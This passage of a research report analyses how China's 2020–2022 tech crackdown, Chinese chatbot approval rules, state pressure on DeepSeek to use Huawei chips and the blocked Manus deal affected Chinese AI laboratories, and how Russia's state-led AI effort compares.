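The ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York in June 2021, and within days the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, opened a security review. In July 2022 it fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan and two of its executives 1 million yuan each. DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* shows that the decision cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The last two took effect after the review began. Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022) calculates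 that the fine exceeded 4 percent of Didi's annual revenue. The maximum under the Personal Information Protection Law is 5 percent.

Tutoring companies fared worst. In July 2021 the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a guideline that banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. New Oriental, one of the largest, dismissed 60,000 people and lost 80 percent of its revenue that year, according to TechNode's *Chinese tech giants are still slashing headcounts* (2022).

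The pressure began to ease in 2022. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant about 7 billion yuan, and days later the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, praised the platforms' investments in new technology. China Briefing's *China Signals Support for Platform Companies Amid Easing 'Tech Crackdown'* described this as a sign that the campaign had achieved its aims. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek. Supervision continued, however. That November the market regulator published draft antitrust compliance guidance for platforms, according to PYMNTS's *China Unveils Draft Antitrust Guidance for Internet Platforms* (2025).

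### What the government wanted

Officials said the platform guidelines were meant to ensure fair competition, the Didi case to protect personal data and national security, and the tutoring ban to reduce children's workload. The leadership also spoke of curbing the "disorderly expansion of capital," a phrase broad enough to cover almost any large private company.

Some of these reasons were good ones. Forcing merchants to use a single platform harms competition, and Zhao's *Regulating big tech in China* reports that shares in Alibaba's competitors rose when the investigation began. But Ant's share sale stopped so soon after Ma's speech that many observers concluded the leadership also wanted to discipline businessmen who had become too independent. MacroPolo (2024), a research group that studied China's economy, connects the crackdown with Beijing's wish to build growth on "hard tech" such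 as chips and robots. None of these motives, stated or inferred, involved telling AI researchers how to do their work.

### Measuring the damage

Zhao found that Alibaba's shares fell by about 15 percent relative to the market when the antitrust investigation started. An index of Chinese internet companies lost 52.2 percent between February 2021 and March 2022, although other events also affected it. When an investigation ended, the target's shares rose sharply, presumably because investors then knew how bad the penalty was. A lower share price doesn't stop a profitable company from paying for research, but it makes employees' shares worth less and raising money more expensive.

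The most informative study of start-ups, *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship* by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, compares industries in the year before and the year after the February 2021 guidelines. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Didi, Meituan or JD.com had a strong presence in 41 of the industries but not in the other 127. Relative to the others, the 41 industries had 22.66 percent fewer investments a month and 17.37 percent fewer new firms after the guidelines, mainly because early-stage funding shrank.

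*Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version, reports averages that make the result look less dramatic. They exclude investments by the six platforms. In the 41 industries, the average number of investments per industry fell from 3.43 a month to 3.08, which could be chance. In the other industries, it rose from 3.84 to 5.18. The gap therefore opened mostly because investors became more active elsewhere. The number of new firms fell in both groups, from 5.91 a month to 2.90 in the 41 industries and from 5.84 to 3.93 in the rest. Either something besides the guidelines was discouraging founders, or the databases had not yet picked up all the newest companies.

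AI is not among the 41 industries, which include games, payments, food delivery and tutoring. The earlier version's main sample also left out industries that the government had consistently supported under its manufacturing plan, Made in China 2025. So the study shows that the campaign discouraged start-ups near the platforms, but it doesn't show whether the campaign hurt AI companies or shifted money to them.

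In a separate study, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used online job advertisements and company registrations to measure how the ban harmed the tutoring industry. Within four months of the ban, job postings had fallen by 89 percent and new firms by 50 percent, while closures had tripled. Their summary, *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban*, estimates that more than three million job openings disappeared. Firms that taught art and sports, which the government was encouraging, also shrank, partly because the same entrepreneurs owned both kinds of business. Founders in other industries could reasonably worry that their business might be next, but neither study measures that fear among AI founders.

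There is less evidence of canceled research. BNN Bloomberg's *Xi's Tech Crackdown Fuels Another Crisis* describes companies pulling out of promising businesses, which isn't the same as closing laboratories. Alibaba's research spending fell after its fine. The NDRC counted more than 500 billion yuan of research spending and over 50,000 patents at the ten largest platform companies from 2020 to 2022, but it published those figures while trying to restore confidence. Without earlier figures for comparison, they can't show whether the crackdown reduced the companies' research.

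### Other causes of the slump

According to Science|Business' *China is turning away from a private-led system*, China's venture capital market was one and a half times the size of Europe's in 2020. By 2024 it had shrunk to $33 billion, compared with $51 billion in Europe and $178 billion in the United States. The article attributes the decline to the crackdown, weak growth at home, and the trade and technology war with Washington, but the total alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

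Part of the decline started earlier. American venture investment in China peaked at $17.4 billion in 2018, and *China tech's venture capital boom is going cold* (Elegant, 2020) cites a forecast that it would drop to $4 billion in 2019. Funding for AI companies also fell significantly that year, as investors became stricter about which start-ups were viable, according to *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025). *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022) found that independent funds invested less in the industries most exposed to the trade war, while government funds did not cut back.

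Rong and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing industries over the same months, which removes the effect of shocks that hit every industry equally. Their data also end in January 2022, nine months before Washington broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. But their baseline year was the first year of the pandemic, when many online businesses boomed, so some of the later drop may have been a return to normal. They found that the two groups of industries had followed similar trends before the guidelines, which makes a return to normal less likely to explain the whole effect.

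The layoffs are weaker evidence that the crackdown did harm. BNN Bloomberg reported that many technology companies avoided mass dismissals in 2021 and cut jobs in 2022, when the authorities were easing off but the economy was slowing and Covid restrictions continued. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Downturns, Skill Upgrading, and Export-Led Resilience*, analyzed 122 million job advertisements and found that reduced movement during the pandemic led to fewer vacancies. A deepening property slump also hurt growth from late 2021. The number of new technology start-ups then fell by more than 20 percent from 2022 to 2023, according to ministry data in The Diplomat (2024). The campaign was winding down by then, so either it had a lasting effect on founders' confidence or the weak economy caused most of the decline.

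### Did money and engineers move to hard technology?

Some workers did find jobs in industries that Beijing favored. Feng reported in *Hiring among internet giants falls amid China's tech crackdown* that hiring shrank at large internet companies but stayed strong in semiconductors. Yet only 1 percent of the semiconductor industry's new hires were highly skilled technicians. A programmer who built shopping apps can't easily start designing chips, so the campaign probably redirected less talent than job totals suggest.

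Investment had begun shifting toward government funds before the crackdown. According to *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, these funds surged after 2014 and grew faster than private ones. They favored manufacturing and more mature companies, whereas a new AI laboratory needs investors willing to take a risk early. Isabelle Zhang (2025) studied 280 Chinese cities over twenty years and found that government funds increased early-stage investment but seemed to discourage entrepreneurship overall, because capital concentrated in the industries the government preferred. Moving money toward hard technology could therefore help chipmakers while leaving fewer start-ups in other fields.

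ChatGPT probably drew more people into AI than the crackdown did. Caixin's *AI Drives a Two-Way Shift in China's Labor Market, Survey Shows* (2026) cites a vice president of the recruitment site Zhaopin, who said AI-related hiring had surged since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The crackdown's most severe measures were more than a year old when ChatGPT was released.

### Approval rules for chatbots

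A chatbot can embarrass a government in ways that a shopping app can't. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require generated content to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion. Companies whose public services could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The first large group of chatbots, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the general public at the end of that month, nine months after ChatGPT's release.

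*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical standard from 2024, sets the requirements for passing. The developer tests the model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of its answers must be acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones. The second limit prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything. Developers also should not collect training data from a source if more than 5 percent of it is illegal or harmful.

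These rules affect technical work more than the antitrust fines did. They influence what goes into a model, take engineers' time, and can delay a release while foreign rivals learn from their users. But they exempt research and development that isn't offered to the public in China, so a laboratory can train and test a model internally without approval. Developers can also add most refusals after pretraining, the most expensive stage, which limits the rules' effect on the model's general abilities. Refusal rates are easy to measure, and laboratories can choose how to meet the targets.

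### The Manus order

Pressure on AI companies has since shifted toward their ownership. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, an AI agent that does tasks such as market research and coding, for more than $2 billion. Manus came from Butterfly Effect, a Chinese start-up that had moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. Several Chinese agencies began reviewing the deal in January 2026, and in March the authorities restricted two of the founders from leaving China. In April the NDRC ordered the companies to undo the purchase, which had already closed.

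IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* explains that China claimed authority over the deal because teams in Beijing and Wuhan had built the product. Officials call moving a company's registration abroad to escape scrutiny "Singapore washing." Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, said founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China." According to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, a single anonymous source briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that blocking the deal was partly meant as leverage before a summit between Xi and Donald Trump.

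Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June. In August Manus announced that it was independent again and warned that some users might lose data. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that the founders were back in charge by September, but that the company's ownership was still unsettled and Tencent might become its largest shareholder.

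IBTimes UK also cites reports that Beijing now requires approval before Americans can invest in ByteDance or the AI start-ups Moonshot AI and StepFun. If so, these companies will depend more on domestic investors, and their founders will have fewer ways to sell. That could discourage people from starting AI companies in China even if nobody interferes with existing ones.

### Controlling owners and directing research

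The crackdown mostly left engineers in control of technical decisions, though it reduced some companies' resources and probably some founders' enthusiasm, both of which matter to professional autonomy in Hymans's sense. Alibaba had to change its contracts with merchants, and Didi had to change how it handled customer data, but nobody ordered either company to adopt a particular design for an AI model. The campaign is therefore a poor parallel to Iraq under Hussein Kamel.

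The restrictions on Manus's founders more closely resemble what happened in Iraq's nuclear program because officials put pressure on individuals, but the dispute was about selling the company. Limits on researchers' travel could do more harm if they spread.

The campaign may still have delayed Chinese AI. It was harshest in 2021 and 2022, when American laboratories were developing the models behind ChatGPT, and Chinese platforms worried about further fines had little reason to spend heavily on a technology without an obvious product. But ChatGPT also caught Google unprepared, and Google had faced no such campaign. Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, came close to the frontier within a few years of the crackdown, so any delay was either short or offset by something else.

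The government's pressure on AI laboratories to use Chinese processors is a better test than the crackdown of whether it is starting to interfere in research. A laboratory that switches chips may have to rewrite its training software and accept slower experiments. If officials impose the switch over engineers' objections, they are making a technical decision for the people building the model, which they mostly did not do during the crackdown.

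## How did Chinese laboratories come close to the frontier?

The best Chinese AI models of 2026 trail the best American ones by roughly four to nine months, depending on who measures the gap and how. Private companies built the Chinese models. DeepSeek, the best known of these companies, relied on its founder's money and took no outside investment until 2026. Since 2025, however, officials have pressed it to use Huawei's chips, and state-owned companies have bought stakes in it. Its record is therefore good evidence of what Chinese researchers can do when the government leaves them alone, and some early evidence of how government involvement affects their work.

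### How far behind are they?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, since January. It had earlier put the lag at three months. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the gap roughly measures China's lag, but it leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen 4.

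Three Chinese models from April 2026 scored almost the same on the index. Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, scored 151.6, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, and GLM-5.1, from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), scored 149.9. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 146.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April 2026, scored 158.2. Kimi K2.6 scored between OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. The margins of error are wide, however, and Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, from 148.4 to 159.3, includes GPT-5.5's score.

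Chinese models do worse on tests that their developers haven't seen. According to Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran nine tests, two of them unpublished, and concluded that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek had claimed two to three months. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of the extra gap may arise because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that can degrade them.

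The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, with older American models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

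The gap may have stopped narrowing. In April 2026, AISI measured some of the largest capability jumps it had ever seen in two new American models, and GLM-5.2 only matched models from before those jumps. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models.

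A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when the leaders are improving quickly. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that it matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. By November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, so the scores alone don't show how much the gap really widened. Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag could reach nine months if American companies keep making their models harder to copy.

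The gap between Chinese and American models is more useful in months than in percentages, because 3 percent in a score could mean a month's work or a year's, and a percentage gap can also shrink because a test has become too easy. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of them got everything working, so the trial couldn't rank them by ability, but it did show a large difference in price. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, although OpenAI's budget model cost only $4.35.

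### How Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that had made him rich by trading shares using computer models. High-Flyer had reportedly bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022. DeepSeek had enough chips to run serious experiments from the start, though outsiders still disagree about how many it has acquired since.

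In interviews with 36Kr in 2023 and 2024, Liang said that he mostly hired recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities, and that they could use the company's chips without asking permission. He said that one of DeepSeek's best-known techniques, a more efficient way for a model to keep track of earlier text, began as a young researcher's own idea. These are Liang's claims about a company he owns, but if they are accurate, DeepSeek's researchers had what Hymans calls professional autonomy. By contrast, ICOT, the institute behind Japan's Fifth Generation project, could not choose most of its staff.

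DeepSeek took its first outside money in June 2026. According to Tech Times, Liang wanted to offer employees shares because rivals had begun hiring them away. Tech Times had reported in May that a state AI fund was leading the round, but according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, the fund eventually contributed about 980 million yuan out of 51 billion. Liang himself put in about 20 billion.

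Liang also kept control of DeepSeek. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the other investors had to pay into a partnership that he managed, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. Only the state fund invested directly and kept its votes. Liang told the other investors that he would put basic research and AGI ahead of short-term profit. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* notes that Reuters, which reported the terms, could not verify them independently.

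By October the state's stake was much bigger. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan in a second round, and state-backed investors supplied 27 percent of it, up from 2 percent in the first, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek第2輪千億融資 騰訊寧王領跑 引30家投資人入場*. China Mobile and CITIC Securities put in 8 billion yuan each. 郑 says none of the new investors received voting rights. Together the new investors hold about 17 percent of DeepSeek, so the state-backed ones own a little under 5 percent if shares were allotted in proportion to the money invested.

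DeepSeek's ownership therefore doesn't suggest that the state directs it. But a government can influence a company without shareholder votes. DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, which requires regulators' consent, and its chatbot must meet the state's content rules. Chinese law also obliges organizations to help with state intelligence work. That duty has probably hurt DeepSeek's reputation abroad more than its research. The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* links to reports that in October 2026 Washington banned federal agencies from using DeepSeek.

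### Private laboratories and a state institute

Moonshot, a private laboratory also founded in 2023, came close to the frontier without a hedge fund behind it. It raised money from investors, including Alibaba, and rents its computing power, much of it abroad. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 the following January and K3 in July 2026.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) started earlier and had more official support. The science ministry and the city of Beijing backed its creation as a nonprofit research institute in 2018. In June 2021 BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0, a language model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. At the time, many people took the number of parameters, which are the values a model adjusts in training, as a sign of ability. But Wu Dao 2.0 used only some of its parameters for any given word, so the comparison made it look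 stronger than it was. It did not become a widely used product.

BAAI has since released useful smaller models, such as ones for searching text. But the Chinese models near the top of Epoch's 2026 results come from Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek. BAAI's most important contribution to these companies may have been people. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led Wu Dao, helped found Zhipu, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, also worked on Wu Dao.

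Zhipu falls between the two groups. It grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua, a state university, and city government funds have invested in it. Epoch's table lists GLM-4.6, a 2025 model, under both Zhipu and Tsinghua. But Zhipu also sells to customers, competes for staff and publishes models that outsiders can test. In mid-2026 it had the best open-weight model that AISI had tested. So a laboratory can take public money and still be strong, at least when it is a company that has to keep its customers.

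This comparison favors companies, but it doesn't show that the state managed BAAI badly. BAAI's job was research for the whole field, and it never had as much money as the companies raised after ChatGPT appeared. A fairer test would be a state institute told to build the best model and given billions of yuan to do it. So far, China's government has mostly bought small stakes in companies that were already succeeding instead.

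### Pressure to use Huawei's chips

Officials' reported involvement in DeepSeek's choice of chips is the closest Chinese parallel to Hussein Kamel choosing a method for his engineers. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend processors after it released R1, the model that made it famous, in January. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on the Ascend chips but ran into persistent faults and could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers in the office.

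DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. SemiWiki's *DeepSeek’s next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips* lists the problems as instability, slower connections between chips and weaker software, and gives them as the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch. Several outlets repeated this story, but all relied on the Financial Times, which cited three unnamed sources, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025).

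Beijing was also discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export rules. Officials asked buyers to justify their orders, and Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that they warned AI companies against the H20, citing security and quality. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* adds that the government reviewed the security of Nvidia's chips. Such guidance affects every Chinese laboratory, so comparing DeepSeek with other Chinese companies can't show the full harm it does.

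DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 after a second delay. *Bloomberg* (Ведомости, 2026) relays a report that DeepSeek had spent months rewriting its software to run well on Ascend chips. That June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) described Chinese chips as successful at inference but still struggling with training, which is much harder.

This looks like political interference in a technical decision. But while Kamel's engineers in Iraq were afraid to contradict him, DeepSeek's tried the chips, found that they failed at training and went back to Nvidia within months. Nobody seems to have punished DeepSeek for admitting the failure, and officials kept courting the company.

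DeepSeek's setback seems to have been moderate. In December 2025 its V3.2 scored slightly above Moonshot's and Alibaba's latest models on Epoch's index, so it was still in China's leading group despite the failed training run. By mid-2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was ahead of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on AISI's tests. The chip switch could explain part of the gap, but GLM-5.2 was also two months newer, and DeepSeek had lost researchers to rivals.

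The switch may also have been a sensible precaution. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in foreign data centers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. Losing access would do less harm to a laboratory that had already learned to train on Chinese chips. An official who ordered the switch in 2025 could therefore have misjudged the chips but correctly expected tighter American restrictions.

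Liang now presents the change as his own goal. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, he told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority. He may believe this, or he may be telling state-backed investors what they want to hear. DeepSeek still wants Nvidia's chips, though. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*, reports that it doubled the size of its second funding round partly because the price of those chips kept rising.

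DeepSeek's next major model, V5, will be the real test of who makes the company's technical decisions. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train it on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the plan to a Chinese financial newspaper that cited industry sources. By Tom's Hardware's figures, the 950DT version has half the memory of Nvidia's new Rubin chip and about a fifth of the bandwidth. If training goes badly and DeepSeek can still return to Nvidia, the engineers are in charge. If it has to continue with chips that don't work, Hymans's theory would predict frightened managers and false reports of progress.

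### Why the gap closed

One explanation is that Chinese laboratories used distillation, training their models on the answers of stronger American ones. According to The Business Times, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's design.

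Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in accusing them, but other evidence supports the accusation. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models train on the answers of ChatGPT and other American systems. People familiar with Zhipu and Moonshot also told Reuters that better defenses against distillation had slowed both companies, which suggests that they depended on it. One of these people said the defenses had helped delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 even before the November rule on overseas computing.

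Distillation can't be the whole explanation. It gives a laboratory good examples to train on, but engineers don't learn from it how to keep a large training run stable or make a model cheap to use. American models' answers would not have shown DeepSeek how to achieve the savings it reports for V4-Pro. DeepSeek says that when the model handles a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, it needs 27 percent of its predecessor's computation per token and a tenth of the memory for keeping track of the text.

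The use of foreign models resembles espionage in the nuclear programs, but Klaus Fuchs told the Soviets how the bomb worked, while distillation gives a laboratory samples of what a model does without explaining how it works. Hymans would expect good managers to benefit most from either kind of help, and the evidence fits that expectation. Anyone could download open-weight models and send questions to ChatGPT, yet most countries have produced nothing close to the frontier.

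Competition between Chinese laboratories probably mattered a great deal too. If one chooses a bad design, another can overtake it within months, as Zhipu and Moonshot have overtaken DeepSeek on some measures. The laboratories also learn from one another. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on a design very close to the one DeepSeek had published for V3. Luo Fuli, a DeepSeek researcher, left to run the MiMo model team at the phone maker Xiaomi, which is now a serious competitor.

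Few nuclear programs had this kind of competition. States normally ran one bomb project, in secret, so a failure set back the country's whole effort. When Kamel made Iraqi teams compete, they repeated each other's work to please one man. Chinese AI companies also duplicate a lot of effort, but they compete for customers who can compare the results. El Financiero quotes the founder of an American start-up that cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. He said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem. Customers like him push Chinese laboratories toward cheap models more than toward the best ones.

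China's large pool of engineers made this competition possible, since several laboratories could hire capable people at the same time. This supports Gaurav Kampani, who blamed the failure of Iraq's nuclear program partly on a shortage of trained staff, more than Hymans. A smaller authoritarian state could copy DeepSeek's management rules and still have too few researchers.

Epoch's estimates suggest that Chinese laboratories achieved a lot with limited computing power. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 about eleven times as many, though Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150.0. Skilled engineering could explain the similar scores, but Moonshot also had five months to study what GPT-5 could do, and imitating a model usually takes fewer resources than inventing one.

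The freedom of DeepSeek's researchers fits Hymans's argument better than any other part of the story. Nie Rongzhen protected China's bomb scientists from inside the state with the help of powerful allies, and this depended on his faction staying strong. Liang protected his researchers from outside the state by funding the work himself and keeping investors out of decisions. His approach depended mainly on the government taking little interest in a hedge fund's side project, but the government became very interested after DeepSeek released R1.

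He still has voting control, and most of DeepSeek's money has come from private investors. But most of what made DeepSeek a leading laboratory, including the team and the methods behind R1, was in place before officials took a close interest. Nie's scientists likewise tested their bomb two years before the Cultural Revolution. Neither success shows how well a laboratory would work under political pressure.

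## How far has Russia's state-led AI effort got?

A state bank and a few favored companies now lead Russia's AI work. They have produced usable chatbots, most of them adapted from Chinese models, but nothing near the frontier. Vladimir Putin has promoted AI since 2017, whereas China's DeepSeek became a leading laboratory before officials there took much interest in it. Russia's drone makers have done much better than its AI developers under the same ruler and the same sanctions.

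### Putin's plans and the people in charge

In 2017 Putin told schoolchildren in Yaroslavl that whoever led in AI would be "ruler of the world," as the pro-government agency Regnum recalls in *Наш ценностный код. Путин дал указания по развитию ИИ в России*. In October 2019 he approved a national AI strategy by decree. The decree, which Georgetown University's CSET translated as *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation* (2019), required the government to fund the strategy in every budget through 2030 and to report to him each year.

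Putin updated Russia's AI strategy in February 2024. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, the strategy aims to raise Russia's computing capacity from 0.073 exaflop to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) by 2030. It also aims to raise companies' annual investment in AI from 123 billion rubles, about $1.5 billion, to 850 billion. The strategy names the United States and China as the leaders in AI, and it concentrates on applying models that others have developed rather than competing with those two countries in frontier research.

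Since late 2025 Putin has taken more direct control of AI. CNews' *Путин поручил создать национальный план развития и внедрения ИИ в России* (2026) reports that he ordered a national plan for adopting AI and a plan for building data centers, both due by June 1, 2026. In February he created a presidential commission on AI. According to Meduza (2026), its members include the head of the FSB (the security service), the finance minister, Putin's former bodyguard Alexey Dyumin, a former Yandex executive and Sberbank head German Gref. On November 26 Putin added a deputy prime minister as co-chair, according to Kommersant's *Путин включил Чернышенко в комиссию по вопросам ИИ* (2026). In a speech that day, he said that even the latest AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*. He also proposed extending the strategy to 2036.

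Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, is controlled by the state. It develops the GigaChat models and hosts the conference where Putin gave that speech. Yandex, the search company, is privately owned, but the war led its Dutch parent to sell the Russian business to a group of Russian investors in 2024. They paid about 475 billion rubles, after Moscow required a discount of at least half. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, now runs Nebius in the Netherlands. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) notes that Nebius signed a multibillion-dollar contract in 2025 to supply Microsoft with computing power.

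### How Russian are the Russian models?

Parliament passed an AI law in July 2026 that created two categories of model. A Russian company must control every stage of developing a "sovereign" model, while a "national" model may contain foreign open-source parts. bne IntelliNews's *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) argues that the law inadvertently shows how little sovereign AI Russia has. It cites the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, which tested the main Russian models and concluded that those from Yandex, T-Bank, the phone company MTS and the online retailer Wildberries were all built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The exception was GigaChat, which failed some fairly basic tasks and whose developers said it was inspired by DeepSeek's V3.

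Independent scores for Russian models are scarce, and a newspaper's trial is much weaker evidence than the tests that Epoch AI and AISI run on Chinese models, so a precise estimate of Russia's lag in months would be unreliable. But Sberbank doesn't claim to lead. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, Sberbank executive Alexander Vedyakhin said the models it offers to friendly countries would at first be "in some areas not as smart" as Anthropic's or DeepSeek's, but would fit traditional values.

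According to Yandex documentation quoted by bne IntelliNews, the company began training its Alice AI LLM from the finished parameters of a large Qwen model, instead of the usual random parameters. Yandex says this made a full training cycle about ten times faster. Minfin's *Громкие вопросы к «суверенному» ИИ Яндекса* (2026) reports Yandex's statement that Alice AI LLM, which the company calls its own model, handles about 80 percent of requests to its assistant. That figure exaggerates the company's independence if the model still descends from Qwen. In September Yandex also presented an experimental model that it says it trained from scratch, which will be a better test of what its engineers can do.

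Yandex's engineers disclosed that they had started from Qwen, so they weren't faking progress. The misleading claims come mostly from politicians. Sergey Boyarsky, who presented the AI law to parliament, said that only China, the United States and Russia were in the AI race. Outsiders can test a claim like that, at least partly, because Sberbank lets people download GigaChat. They can't check Putin's projection that AI will add more than 11 trillion rubles to Russia's GDP by 2030, because nobody can observe what GDP would have been without AI.

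Russian customers have noticed the difference in quality or price. According to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), Yandex's own models processed 54 percent of the tokens on its cloud platform in the first half of 2026, Qwen 21.2 percent, DeepSeek 13.5 percent and an open-weight model from OpenAI 7.5 percent. Some government bodies also plan to use foreign models. RB.RU's *Российские ведомства планируют использовать для работы зарубежный ИИ* reports that Forbes read the technology plans of 55 government bodies and found that 40 had not yet chosen a model. Among the rest, Qwen was the most popular foreign choice. The transport inspectorate said it picked Qwen for its quality, speed and modest server requirements, though it was considering a switch to GigaChat.

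### Sanctions, money and people

Russia has very little compute. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that is DeepSeek's parent, had reportedly bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by 2022. Together, those chips can do about 0.1 exaflop in the high-precision arithmetic used for supercomputer rankings, and far more in the lower-precision arithmetic used for AI. So the fund alone probably had more compute than the 0.073-exaflop baseline in Russia's strategy. By bne IntelliNews's figures, all of Russia's data centers together have a capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, while xAI's campus near Memphis alone operates at 1.3 gigawatts.

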